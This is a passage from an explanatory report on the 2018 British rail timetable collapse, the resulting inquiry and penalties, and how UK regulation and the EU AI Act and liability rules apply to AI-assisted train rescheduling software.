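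## The May 2018 timetable collapse and Britain's rules for AI

On 20 May 2018, seven months after the Cambrian incident, Britain's railways introduced the biggest timetable change in their history, altering 46 per cent of train times. Services in the north of England and on several routes into London broke down for weeks. The Cambrian investigators had been short of records. This much larger failure left thousands of documents, but no single organisation was answerable for it. AI played no part in the failure; people in several organisations had made the plans months ahead, and most could give a reasonable account of their own share. When railways use rescheduling software, the supplier, infrastructure manager, train companies and dispatchers divide decisions in a similar way.

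### Two late rewrites

The government asked the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), to investigate, and ORR's chair, Stephen Glaister, led the inquiry. The interim report of the *Independent Inquiry into the Timetable Disruption in May 2018* (2018) describes two changes of plan that each forced planners to rewrite a large part of the timetable late.

One part of the collapse began with engineering work in north-west England. The new timetable relied on electric trains between Manchester, Bolton and Wigan, where Network Rail was still putting up the overhead wires. The ground was sandier than its survey had suggested and contained uncharted mine workings, so many of the foundation piles failed. Network Rail replanned the work several times during 2017 and eventually relied on catching up during a Christmas closure of the line. It finished three of the four main projects, but wet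 ground stopped it from completing the last. On 5 January 2018 a programme board chaired by the Department for Transport postponed the electrification. The train company Northern now had to run diesel trains on services planned for electric ones. It had to reassign 47 diesel vehicles and rewrite almost its whole timetable in 16 weeks, a job that normally takes 40.

The other rewrite concerned Thameslink, a group of routes through central London run by Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR). Here the engineering work finished on time, but an attempt to reduce risk caused trouble. GTR was due to run 20 trains an hour in each direction from May 2018, and an industry board suggested starting with 18. GTR sent the department its options in May 2017, but the Secretary of State did not give final approval until the end of October. Everyone assumed that planners could keep the existing draft and delete two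 more trains an hour, but doing so left some stations with unacceptably long gaps between trains. On 12 January, a week after the decision about Bolton, GTR therefore asked for a substantially different timetable.

Network Rail's timetable planners had to do both jobs at once. They are supposed to give train companies a finished timetable 12 weeks before it starts. Northern received its new version 11 weeks ahead. GTR received its version less than six weeks ahead, and it was not final until 24 April.

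### Trains without drivers

A finished timetable still needs drivers who know the route and the type of train. A company assigns vehicles to the services, divides the driving into shifts, and then, after consulting staff, assigns the shifts to drivers. Neither company had time to do this properly. Northern also had too few opportunities to train drivers, partly because engineering work kept closing the lines. Another route, from Blackpool to Preston, reopened three weeks late. Its drivers then needed retraining under their contracts, although no regulation required it.

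GTR had more warning, because it had predicted in 2016 that it would lack trained drivers in May 2018. It planned to put a second driver who knew the route on trains through central London. It finished its rosters on 18 May, two days before the timetable changed, and hoped to fill the gaps in them with overtime.

| | Northern | GTR |
|---|---|---|
| Trains planned per weekday | 2,810 | 3,880 |
| Trains that did not run | about 310 | about 470 |
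| Delay minutes attributed to the company, week before the change | 18,300 | 10,700 |
| Delay minutes attributed to the company, first week after | 42,300 | 32,600 |

On both networks, roughly one train in eight or nine failed to run, not counting trains the companies had cancelled in advance. According to GTR, more than 474,000 passengers used its worst-affected routes each weekday. Northern introduced a reduced timetable on 4 June, but GTR did not introduce one until 15 July.

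ORR's inquiry could not establish that an earlier timetable would have saved GTR's service. GTR submitted an analysis suggesting that more time would have let it use its drivers better, but it had never tested its plans against the risks it knew about. Northern had less opportunity to prepare, yet as late as 9 May it told the regional transport authority that it expected to run a full service.

### Why nobody took charge

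Glaister wrote in his foreword that it was unclear who was responsible for what, and that "Nobody took charge." Several organisations had seen part of the problem.

| Organisation | What it knew | Why it did not prevent the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Network Rail's project team | The electrification was slipping | It concentrated on finishing the work |
| Network Rail's System Operator, which produces the timetable | Late work threatened the timetable | It expected others to overrule it |
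| Department for Transport | The progress of the main programmes | It relied on the industry's advice |
| Northern | Time was too short | It asked to keep the old timetable, and Network Rail refused |
| GTR | Trained drivers would be scarce | It trusted its own contingency plans |
| ORR | The timetable would be late | It did not examine whether companies could operate it |

The inquiry judged that the System Operator had been in the best position to act, because it sat on the programme boards, had warned about the electrification in autumn 2017, and alone decided which assumptions went into the timetable. It could have pressed for a timetable that did not depend on the new wires. Its managers replied that the project team's advice would have prevailed, because such a timetable would have delayed benefits to passengers. The inquiry accepted that this might be true but found little evidence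 that they had pressed for one.

By January 2018 it was probably too late to stop the new timetable without disrupting passengers. The inquiry concluded that every option then available would have caused disruption, and that the last real chance to stop had been the previous autumn. At that point the harm was still only a possibility, and nobody had the job of weighing that possibility for the railway as a whole.

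ORR investigated its own role as well as those of the other organisations, using a separate review under the Chief Inspector of Railways for its own part. The interim report includes criticism of ORR. ORR did not use legal powers to demand documents, so the inquiry relied on what the organisations chose to provide. ORR acknowledged that this makes the inquiry a weak basis for punishing anyone, but the organisations largely agreed on the sequence of events.

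A similar gap could open around a rescheduling program. The supplier can show that its solver works, and the infrastructure manager that it chose the weights after consultation. The company running train L may have had a commercial reason to withhold passenger numbers, and the dispatcher may have had eight seconds to decide. If L then waits for a nearly empty express every evening, all four can defend what they did. Someone needs the authority to suspend the program and must see enough of the whole arrangement to know when to suspend it.

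In its final report (December 2018), the Office of Rail and Road recommended a stronger capacity for advice, audit and assurance across the whole railway, independent of individual programmes. It also urged the industry to become more willing to give and receive bad news. The second recommendation is harder to put into practice, since the System Operator had already passed on the bad news.

### The penalty for poor information

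Nobody had a legal duty to make the whole timetable change work, but GTR had a clear duty to inform its passengers. Its licence requires it to give them appropriate, accurate and timely information so that they can plan and make their journeys, even during disruption. The Office of Rail and Road fined GTR £5 million for breaching that condition between 20 May and 15 July 2018 (*Final Penalty Notice*, 2019).

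ORR accepted that perfect information was impossible at first, and it did not criticise GTR for running as many trains as it could, but it complained that the information did not improve. GTR had a list of withdrawn trains but did not make clear until 25 June which ones would stay cancelled until further notice. It changed other services overnight or later, and passengers sometimes learned of a change only after the train was due to leave. A train that ran one day might not run or appear on the station screens the next.

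GTR objected that Network Rail's late timetable had caused the trouble, and that an extra train was worth having for commuters even without notice. It also argued that it could not sensibly publish the list of withdrawn trains because the list did not show intermediate stops. ORR answered that railways routinely announce cancellations by time, origin and destination. It concluded that GTR had been negligent at first and had later knowingly accepted the problem. This seems fair, because the late timetable explains the confusion in May much better than it explains why GTR left the list unpublished for five weeks.

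The £5 million fine, about £10.50 for each weekday passenger on the worst-hit routes, went to the government. Transport Focus, the passenger watchdog, would have preferred GTR to spend the money on better information for the passengers affected, but GTR had not offered to do so.

The inquiry had called both companies' information inadequate, but the Office of Rail and Road later decided that Northern had taken all reasonably practicable steps and did not penalise it. Compliance with the licence condition therefore depends on a company's effort, so passengers can be badly informed even when no company has breached it.

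The failings that ORR listed also concern whether and when trains would run, but not the reasons passengers were given, which were not always helpful. GTR described its cancellations as an "operational incident" because it believed its crews were in the wrong places rather than too few. In ORR's passenger research, Northern passengers talked about a lack of drivers, while GTR passengers talked about signal failures. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that passengers guess at the cause when the explanation is vague. Staff could seldom correct them because many were reading the same public app.

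At a single junction, the condition would require L's company to tell passengers promptly that they will be three minutes late, but it probably would not require the company to add that a program chose to send E first.

### Whom passengers held responsible

In January 2019 the research firm BritainThinks held ten focus groups, each with six to eight people, for a government review of the railways. The firm's *Trust in the Rail Sector* (2019) reports that few participants knew who was responsible for the recent disruption. Many named the government, the train company or both, though they were often guessing. Most recognised the name Network Rail, but few knew that it managed the infrastructure, and nobody had heard of Transport Focus.

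The groups included only 60 to 80 people in total, so they cannot show how common this was among the public. Three of the five places where they met (Edinburgh, Mansfield and Wrexham) were also outside the areas where services had collapsed. But even a well-informed passenger would have struggled to give a short answer. The Office of Rail and Road's *Inquiry into May 2018 network disruption* lists five organisations that made mistakes, including ORR itself. Participants' general impression that several organisations ran the railway and blamed one another was roughly correct.

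Passengers were also less interested in who was responsible than in hearing that things would improve. They may therefore not need to know which organisation set the weights in a dispatching program, but they need somebody who does know and can make that organisation change the weights.

### One body for track and trains

The government's remedy for divided responsibility is Great British Railways (GBR), a publicly owned body that will bring the management of tracks and trains together. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill* page describes GBR as the network's "directing mind". The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 5 November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords on 11 June 2026.

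The bill was still not law in November 2026. The UK Parliament's *Railways Bill* page, last updated on 17 November, lists a Lords version from 26 October as the current text. Ministers announced a further change, to protect fare discounts, in the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment* (2026), dated 9 November. Rail Technology Magazine reported in June that GBR should start work in 2027, about 12 months after the bill becomes law. On that schedule, late 2027 is now about the earliest GBR could start.

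As a single body, GBR should help with some of what went wrong in 2018. Timetable planners and driver trainers would have the same chief executive, who could delay a change without renegotiating contracts between companies. After a failure, passengers and ministers would know where to start asking. GBR would also reduce the "blurred accountability" that Transport Focus complained of in *Office of Rail and Road Glaister timetable crisis report* (2018), its response to the final report.

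But the two sides arguing over who should judge whether the wires would be ready were both part of Network Rail, which did not settle the question in time. GBR will have the same problem on a larger scale unless it gives someone that decision and a deadline for making it.

Merging organisations also removes people with a reason to object. In February 2018 Northern formally asked Network Rail to keep the old timetable across the country. Network Rail refused, citing its commitments to other companies and changes to tracks and trains that it could not reverse. The inquiry could not tell whether Northern's idea would have worked, but the request left a dated record that an outside company had expected problems. Inside GBR, someone might raise the same worry at a meeting and take it no further. Delay payments would also become a weaker outside check, because money paid by GBR's track operations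 to its train operations would stay within one organisation.

The loss matters most for companies that remain outside GBR, such as freight companies. If GBR holds a freight train so that one of its own can pass, it will be choosing between a customer and itself. German train companies face a similar conflict of interest at DB InfraGO, though it is a separate company within the Deutsche Bahn group. An optimiser that minimised passenger delay could heavily favour GBR's trains even if nobody intended to discriminate, because freight trains carry no passengers.

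### Appeals against Great British Railways

In its 2025 consultation on the reform, the government proposed that ORR hear train companies' appeals against GBR's decisions about track access. The bill also provides for a passenger watchdog, which the Department for Transport's *The passenger watchdog* (2025) describes. The UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2026) treat the watchdog and the access rules as separate subjects.

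An access appeal suits a company that has been refused a place in the timetable. A company whose train waited three minutes at a junction would instead have to challenge the rule or the weights behind the decision.

Its chances would then depend on how much of GBR's decision ORR could review. If ORR could replace GBR's judgement with its own, it could find that the weights were unfair and order a change. If it could check only whether GBR had acted lawfully and followed its own policy, GBR might win by showing that it had applied the weights consistently, even if they were unfair. That defence would be easier to make for a consistent program than for human dispatchers, whose decisions vary.

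ORR would also depend heavily on GBR for evidence. ORR failed to foresee the 2018 collapse partly because its information came from an industry that had not foreseen it either, but it could at least compare Network Rail's account with those of separate train companies. Once most trains belong to GBR, there will be fewer independent accounts, so automatic records of dispatching decisions will become more important.

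### The regulator's plan for AI

In January 2026, three ministers wrote to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) to ask how it would enable safe innovation with AI. ORR answered in May with its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). It will apply existing safety and economic rules and does not intend to regulate AI itself. Its aim is for the use of AI in regulated activities to remain "transparent, governable, auditable" and consistent with the law, but the plan does not define the three quoted words.

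The plan contains six actions. The most important for control rooms is a Digital Safety Strategy, with a companion chapter on the main risks. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) wants railways to manage the risks of digital systems, including AI, within their ordinary safety management, and it wants manufacturers to cooperate more with the railways that use their products. The Cambrian incident shows why such cooperation is worthwhile, since Network Rail had not fully understood the product it was buying. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised the strategy by the end of September 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

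When published, the strategy is unlikely to cover fairness or explanations of delay. The Office of Rail and Road (2025) described the strategy's purpose as managing health and safety risks when it advertised a contract worth about £25,000 for consultants to help develop it.

By the end of 2026, ORR also plans to update its guidance on how railway safety regulations and the standard method of risk assessment apply to AI. A recent review found that few people in the industry knew about the existing guidance and standards. By March 2027, ORR will report on whether regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new approaches for a limited time under supervision, could help where the rules are uncertain. A sandbox could be a good place to test explanations on working signallers, although ORR does not suggest this use.

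Another action covers ORR's own use of AI to look for patterns in passenger complaints and other data. This might reveal a station where information is regularly poor, but it would probably miss the commuters on L who lose three minutes every morning, because few people complain about such a short delay. None of the six actions deals with explaining a delay or the order of trains.

### Faster timetables and the pathfinder projects

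GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railway, published *Artificial Intelligence in Rail: The Industry Action Plan* in April 2026. According to ORR's summary, the plan sets out shared work on data, skills, governance, assurance and adoption, and argues that AI does not need wholly new assurance methods. GBRX is also supporting "pathfinder" projects, which test particular uses of AI in real operations. Two concern automated timetable generation and network operations.

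In 2018, the System Operator and the train companies did not have enough staff to prepare one timetable with the Bolton electrification and another without it, so they had to bet on one outcome. Automated timetabling software that could draft both would have made the bet unnecessary, at least for the timetable itself.

The dates in the inquiry's account give a rough idea of how much time instant timetabling could have saved. Northern submitted its revised requests at the end of January and received a timetable on 5 March, so it would have gained about five weeks. GTR waited from 12 January to 9 April and would have gained about twelve. Those are upper limits, because people would still have had to check the results and settle conflicts between companies. Drivers would have needed just as much training. The inquiry found no evidence that the lack of better timetabling technology was a primary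 cause of the collapse.

Managers who believe that software can produce a new timetable in a day may postpone a difficult decision until only a day is left to produce one, forgetting that staff then need months to prepare. A railway using such software would still need a fixed date after which the plan could not change.

The network operations project is closer to rescheduling. ORR intends to use the pathfinders to learn how AI works in practice and where its approach may need to adapt, so they are a good opportunity to decide what a dispatching program must record. Adding a log to a trial is much easier than adding one to a system already in daily use, as Network Rail found when it looked into a data logger for the Cambrian line.

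### A public record of algorithms

The British government already has a standard for disclosing software of this kind, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies use it to describe algorithmic tools that influence decisions affecting the public. Each record names the tool's owner and explains the tool's purpose, data and risks, and the part people play in the decision. Government departments and some of the public bodies attached to them must use the standard. ORR's plan does not mention the standard.

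There is a good case for recording GBR's dispatching software, because GBR will be publicly owned and a program that delays thousands of people a day clearly affects the public. A useful entry would state what the program minimises, who approved the weights, which company supplied it and whether it can act without a dispatcher's approval. The commuters on L could then learn that the railway counts minutes of train delay and ignores how full the trains are. They could object to that rule through the watchdog or their MP, even if they never found out why L waited on a particular morning.

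A public record describes a tool in general, so it cannot replace a log of individual decisions. It will also become outdated if engineers change the tool's weights and nobody updates the record. Giving the version number and the date of the last change would make outdated records easier to notice.

### Existing law and its limits

Britain has good reasons not to write a separate law for railway AI. Passengers suffer the same harm whether a person or a program causes it, and ORR could fine GTR without establishing which had removed trains from the screens. A special law would also need a definition of AI, and railway software fits such definitions badly. ARS follows fixed rules, and Deutsche Bahn's assistant is an optimiser with a small learned component. A duty that applied only to AI might not cover ARS and might lead to disputes over whether it covered the assistant, although both systems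 help decide which train waits. Existing rules already apply, whereas a new law could take years.

The clearest of those rules concern safety. The Office of Rail and Road's *Command, controlling and signalling* explains that command, control and signalling systems are fundamental because they keep trains a safe distance apart and prevent conflicting movements. A program could therefore hold the same company's trains every day for a year and still pass every safety assessment.

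Britain's economic rules address some of what the other rules leave out. The licence condition requires information about when trains will run, and delay attribution makes Network Rail justify some of its choices between trains. But most small delays are not investigated. This gap existed before AI. Software makes it more serious, because one badly chosen weight can affect every junction in a control area, but also easier to close, because a program can record the alternatives it evaluated, which a busy signaller cannot do.

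ORR could close much of the gap without new legislation by defining "auditable" for any software that helps decide the order of trains, whether or not it uses machine learning. Its experience in 2018 is a reason to be specific. That February, ORR looked at the options Network Rail was considering for the May timetable, checked that Network Rail had consulted the train companies, and did no further analysis. The process appeared sound, but three months later hundreds of trains a day were not running. An audit of a dispatching program could miss problems in the same way if it required only a policy, a risk assessment and the name of a responsible manager. A stronger audit would take a sample of saved conflicts, force the opposite train order in each, and check whether any company's trains had waited more often than the published weights could justify.

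## What European law requires of rescheduling software

Britain relies on its existing railway law, but the European Union has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Most rescheduling software is not high-risk, and the Act does not guarantee any openness about how it reaches decisions, although people often assume the opposite on both points because railways are critical infrastructure. A program that recommends sending E before L is probably not high-risk, and even if it were, the Act would give the passengers on L no right to an explanation.

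*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI and narrowed the definition that matters most to railways.

### Whether the software counts as AI

The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Josyula's learned models clearly do this. The Act probably doesn't cover ARS, because its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

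It is less clear whether the Act covers Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, includes "search and optimisation" in a new list of AI types for the bodies that assess products. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some learned models that only speed up an established optimisation method, which is roughly what ADA-PMB's learned hints do. Deutsche Bahn could therefore argue that the Act does not cover its program at all. A company whose trains had waited could argue that it does, but would gain little by winning.

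### Two routes to high risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not include railways.

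European law does treat railways as important, and a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities covers both infrastructure managers and train companies. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the Annex III entry can apply to an organisation's AI only if a country has designated that organisation under the directive. A designated infrastructure manager could still fall outside the entry, because it manages rail traffic rather than road traffic. The entry probably omits railways because trains and signalling already have their own safety laws, which the second route uses.

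That route goes through Annex I, a list of European product laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* shows the directive on rail interoperability, which sets common technical requirements for Europe's railways, in Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products under Section B, which also covers cars, ships and aircraft, only a few articles apply: the classification rule, a new article on testing, and final provisions that mostly amend other laws.

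One of those provisions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 106*, obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account whenever it adopts new rail specifications concerning AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They will bind railways only once the Commission has written them into rail legislation, and it has some freedom over how much to include because it only has to take them into account.

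The EU has made a firmer commitment to AI requirements for machinery than for rail. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but also obliged the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. Rail has no such deadline, and Article 106 does not mention logs or serious incidents. The introductory text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute says only that laws like the rail directive will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

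If the Commission copied every requirement into rail law, the supplier would have to tell the infrastructure manager how the program works, what its limits are and how staff should supervise it. Dispatchers would probably benefit, and so would investigators, who could rely on automatic logs. But under the Act's transparency requirement for high-risk systems, the supplier owes this information only to the organisation that uses the system, not to E's owner or the passengers on L.

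The division between the sections also has an odd effect on staff training. The Act requires organisations that supply or use AI to support their staff's understanding of it. Read literally, the rule on Section B removes this duty for a railway system once the system becomes high-risk, unless rail legislation restores it. The Act would then require a railway to help staff understand its delay forecaster, but not an AI that controlled train movements.

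### What makes a program a safety component

To be high-risk through Annex I, a system must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself. The law must also require the product to undergo a check by an independent body, or an equivalent procedure, before it goes on sale.

A system is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system with some other purpose is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment added two paragraphs to Article 6 to clarify this. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Under paragraph 1b, the exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if its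 supplier calls it an efficiency tool.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, illustrate the difference with household heating. An AI that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide, even though it has no safety function. An AI that only plans when to turn the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure leaves people cold or with a higher bill. The Commission does not count inconvenience, purely financial loss or minor service degradation as danger unless a safety hazard is involved, and most of the harm that rescheduling causes is of these kinds.

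Applied to three railway systems, the test gives these results.

| System | Purpose | Effect of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay forecaster | Tells passengers and staff when trains will arrive | People plan around wrong times | Almost certainly not |
| Recommender above an interlocking | Reduces delay | Trains wait in a poor order | Probably not |
| System that issues movement commands | Tells trains how far and how fast they may go | Trains could collide or derail | Yes |

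The forecaster is the easiest case, provided that people use it only for its intended purpose. If a railway used the forecasts to tell track workers how long they had before the next train, an error could kill someone. The railway would then be using the system for safety, even if the supplier's manual gave a different purpose.

The last row is also fairly clear. The European Commission's rail example is an AI on board a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. The equipment that sent speed restrictions to trains on the Cambrian line would also have qualified if it had used AI.

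### The recommender and its nearest relatives

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives no example of a program that decides which train goes first. Its closest examples concern roads and power grids. In one, a system that analyses road traffic to improve its flow is not high-risk if it does not directly trigger changes on the road. In the other, a tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning does not cause an outage. A program that recommends "E first" to a dispatcher is much like these systems, and the interlocking is a further safeguard.

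The comparison with traffic analysis is weaker for software that acts on its own decisions. The same page lists as high-risk an intelligent traffic control system that gives some road users priority over others. The Commission's reasons include collisions, gridlock and the obstruction of ambulances. The Austrian prototype, which acts when its countdown runs out, resembles this system more closely. A railway could argue that its interlocking prevents collisions, but interlocking does not prevent gridlock.

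Stationary trains can also be dangerous. In March 2018, passengers on stranded trains near Lewisham in London climbed down onto tracks with a live electric rail. Passengers might do the same if a malfunction trapped a dozen crowded trains between stations on a hot afternoon. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, so this argument would fail for a quiet rural line, but a regulator could reasonably accept it for an automatic system on a busy urban railway.

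Whether a recommender is a safety component can also depend on the line. One that is harmless near Frankfurt could become a safety component if a railway used it on a line under manual telephone block, where no interlocking corrects a mistaken train order.

These road and grid examples are an imperfect guide to railways. They explain Annex III, under which a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, as McCann FitzGerald points out. The product route that applies to railways is wider, because a component qualifies if its failure would be dangerous. The examples are also inconsistent. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdowns but not if it detects them for an operator to check, and a supplier could describe the same product either way.

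Even if a recommender's failure would be dangerous, the Act would class it as high-risk only if it also had to undergo an independent check. The rail directive provides for this check on structural subsystems, such as signalling equipment. It treats traffic planning and management as part of a functional subsystem, which consists largely of operating procedures. A system that issued movement commands would belong to the signalling and need the check, but a separate dispatching program might not.

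None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the general chapter of the same guidance, are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's page of examples still refers readers to the draft. The final version will need at least one correction, because the draft lists the articles that applied to Section B before the amendment.

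### Three exemptions for critical infrastructure

Passenger groups might ask the EU to add railways to the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III of the AI Act. Rescheduling software with a safety role would then have to meet the Act's full technical requirements. But the change would not give the public an explanation, because the Act exempts systems in that entry from three of its main provisions on openness.

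Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers every entry in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Even without that exception, the passengers on L would struggle to use it, because the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A three-minute wait would not meet these conditions, but being trapped for hours in an overheated train might.

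The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, again with an exemption for critical infrastructure. Such an assessment would suit a railway quite well. The infrastructure manager would have to identify the groups of people likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the way to complain. The manager might notice, for example, that a program which changes platforms at short notice to save two minutes makes wheelchair users miss their trains. Organisations send the results to a supervisory authority, so under the exemption officials lose this information more directly than the public does.

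The third exemption is from registration in the EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires suppliers to register most Annex III systems there, but critical infrastructure systems only at national level. Even AI for law enforcement and border control goes into the EU database, in a section closed to the public. A researcher or journalist studying a power grid's AI has to find out what each country's register contains and whether anyone outside government may read it.

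Article 86 could give dispatchers a right to an explanation that it does not give passengers whose trains are held. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, and the exemptions do not apply to that entry. If a railway assessed its dispatchers with the "mirroring" software from the AI4REALNET project and denied one a promotion because of the results, that dispatcher could ask for an explanation.

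### The case for secrecy

None of the three articles includes a reason for its exemption, but security is the obvious one. In October 2022, saboteurs cut cables at two distant places in Germany, disabling both the main and backup connections of the railway's radio system and stopping trains across much of northern Germany for about three hours. The saboteurs apparently knew which cables to cut. A public description of the software that runs a railway, the data it depends on and what happens when it fails could help someone plan a similar attack.

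A formula can also reveal how little an attacker has to change. In the example of L and E, the order reverses if L's passenger count falls from 200 to below 160. An attacker who knew this and could alter the count would only have to lower it by 41, which staff might not notice. Across a whole control area, an attacker could look for the few false figures that would cause the most delay.

An individual right to an explanation is also more practical for decisions about one person, such as the refusal of a loan, than for the choice between L and E, which affects 320 people at once. If a control centre makes 1,000 such choices a day and one affected passenger in a thousand asks for an explanation, staff have to answer 320 requests a day, mostly about a few minutes' delay.

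The main objection to the exemptions is that they remove public scrutiny where people depend on a system most. Someone who distrusts a bank's AI can try another bank, but a household cannot choose another power grid, and a commuter often has only one railway. The organisations that run such networks are usually monopolies, so public criticism is one of the few pressures on them.

The exemptions are also broader than the security argument requires. An attacker who can alter passenger counts can already do harm without knowing the formula, for instance by setting every count to zero. Knowing the formula would make the attack more efficient, but protecting the data would prevent it. E's owner needs to know the threshold of 160 passengers to judge whether the decision was fair. European rail law will require infrastructure managers to publish their rules for handling delays, including any they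 set for optimisation, so lawmakers evidently do not consider that kind of information too dangerous to release.

A narrower exemption would keep live data, network layouts and details of defences secret, but require the organisation to publish what its program minimises and who approved the weights. Explanations of individual decisions could come days later, when they would be of little use for an attack on that day's traffic. The railway could avoid writing hundreds of letters by publishing one explanation for each decision that caused more than a set amount of delay. Some information, such as passenger figures, can be commercially secret and would still have to stay with the regulator. This would be a better compromise than an exemption that protects a program's purpose as strictly as the location of a cable.

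### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment replaced a single date for most high-risk systems, 2 August 2026, with later ones.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 106, on AI in future rail specifications |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
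| No date | High-risk requirements in rail legislation |

The last row matters most to railways. The classification of rail AI will take effect on 2 August 2028, but a high-risk rail system will have few new duties if the Commission has not adopted new specifications by then.

Unfinished standards were one reason for the delay. Suppliers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

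A system placed on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment's introductory text extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells one unit before that date can go on selling the unchanged design. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. If it does not, a program could go into service in 2027, be retrained to make quite different decisions by 2030 and still be exempt.

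Before then, railways may want to test high-risk systems on real traffic. A new article, 60a, lets countries permit such tests for products under Section B. They must first adopt a framework that includes an agreed test plan and "effective governance and accountability arrangements". The framework must also include many of the Act's ordinary conditions for tests, but not the one that requires suppliers to register each test. A country could add that condition itself, which would at least let passengers find out that a test was under way.

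### Who pays for harm

The AI Act does not provide compensation for people injured by faulty software. They may be able to claim it under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed over whether that directive covered software as a product.

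The new directive settles that argument by treating software as a product, whether it arrives on a disk or runs on a supplier's server. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The manufacturer is liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects introduced by updates under its control. A court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. An infrastructure manager that develops a program for its own use can count as the manufacturer, so Deutsche Bahn could be liable for defects in a program it wrote itself.

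Injured people often cannot examine how the software works. Under the directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The power to order disclosure is the closest that the laws described here come to requiring an explanation for someone harmed by rescheduling software.

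The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. In a case about AI, the claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the system works. The defendant can rebut either presumption with evidence.

Nobody was hurt on the Cambrian line, but if a train had hit someone at a level crossing that morning, the lost GEST log would have exposed a weakness in these rules. A court can order a defendant to disclose only the evidence it has, so the supplier might not have triggered the first presumption by failing to produce a log that staff had deleted. The claimant would have had to rely on the presumption for complex cases, with help from the trains' own recorders. A supplier that keeps few records has less to disclose, which is another reason to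 make logs compulsory.

The directive provides almost no remedy for delay. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Its introductory text expressly excludes purely economic loss. For example, if the thirty people who missed the last bus because L waited each paid €40 for a taxi, they could not claim the fares under the directive. A train company could not claim either, because only natural persons can.

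A claim for delay would also fail on the more basic ground that the software is not defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and holding the wrong train at a red signal is a bad decision but not unsafe.

Passengers therefore depend on the fixed compensation their train company owes them for long delays, and train companies depend on their contracts with the infrastructure manager. The infrastructure manager's contract with the software supplier determines whether it can recover anything from the supplier, and suppliers usually try to limit what they owe. National negligence law is the remaining way to recover the thirty taxi fares, but German and English courts, for example, rarely award purely economic losses to people who have no contract with the party at fault.

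In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have applied to any kind of damage that national law recognises, so in some countries it might have covered financial losses from delay. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

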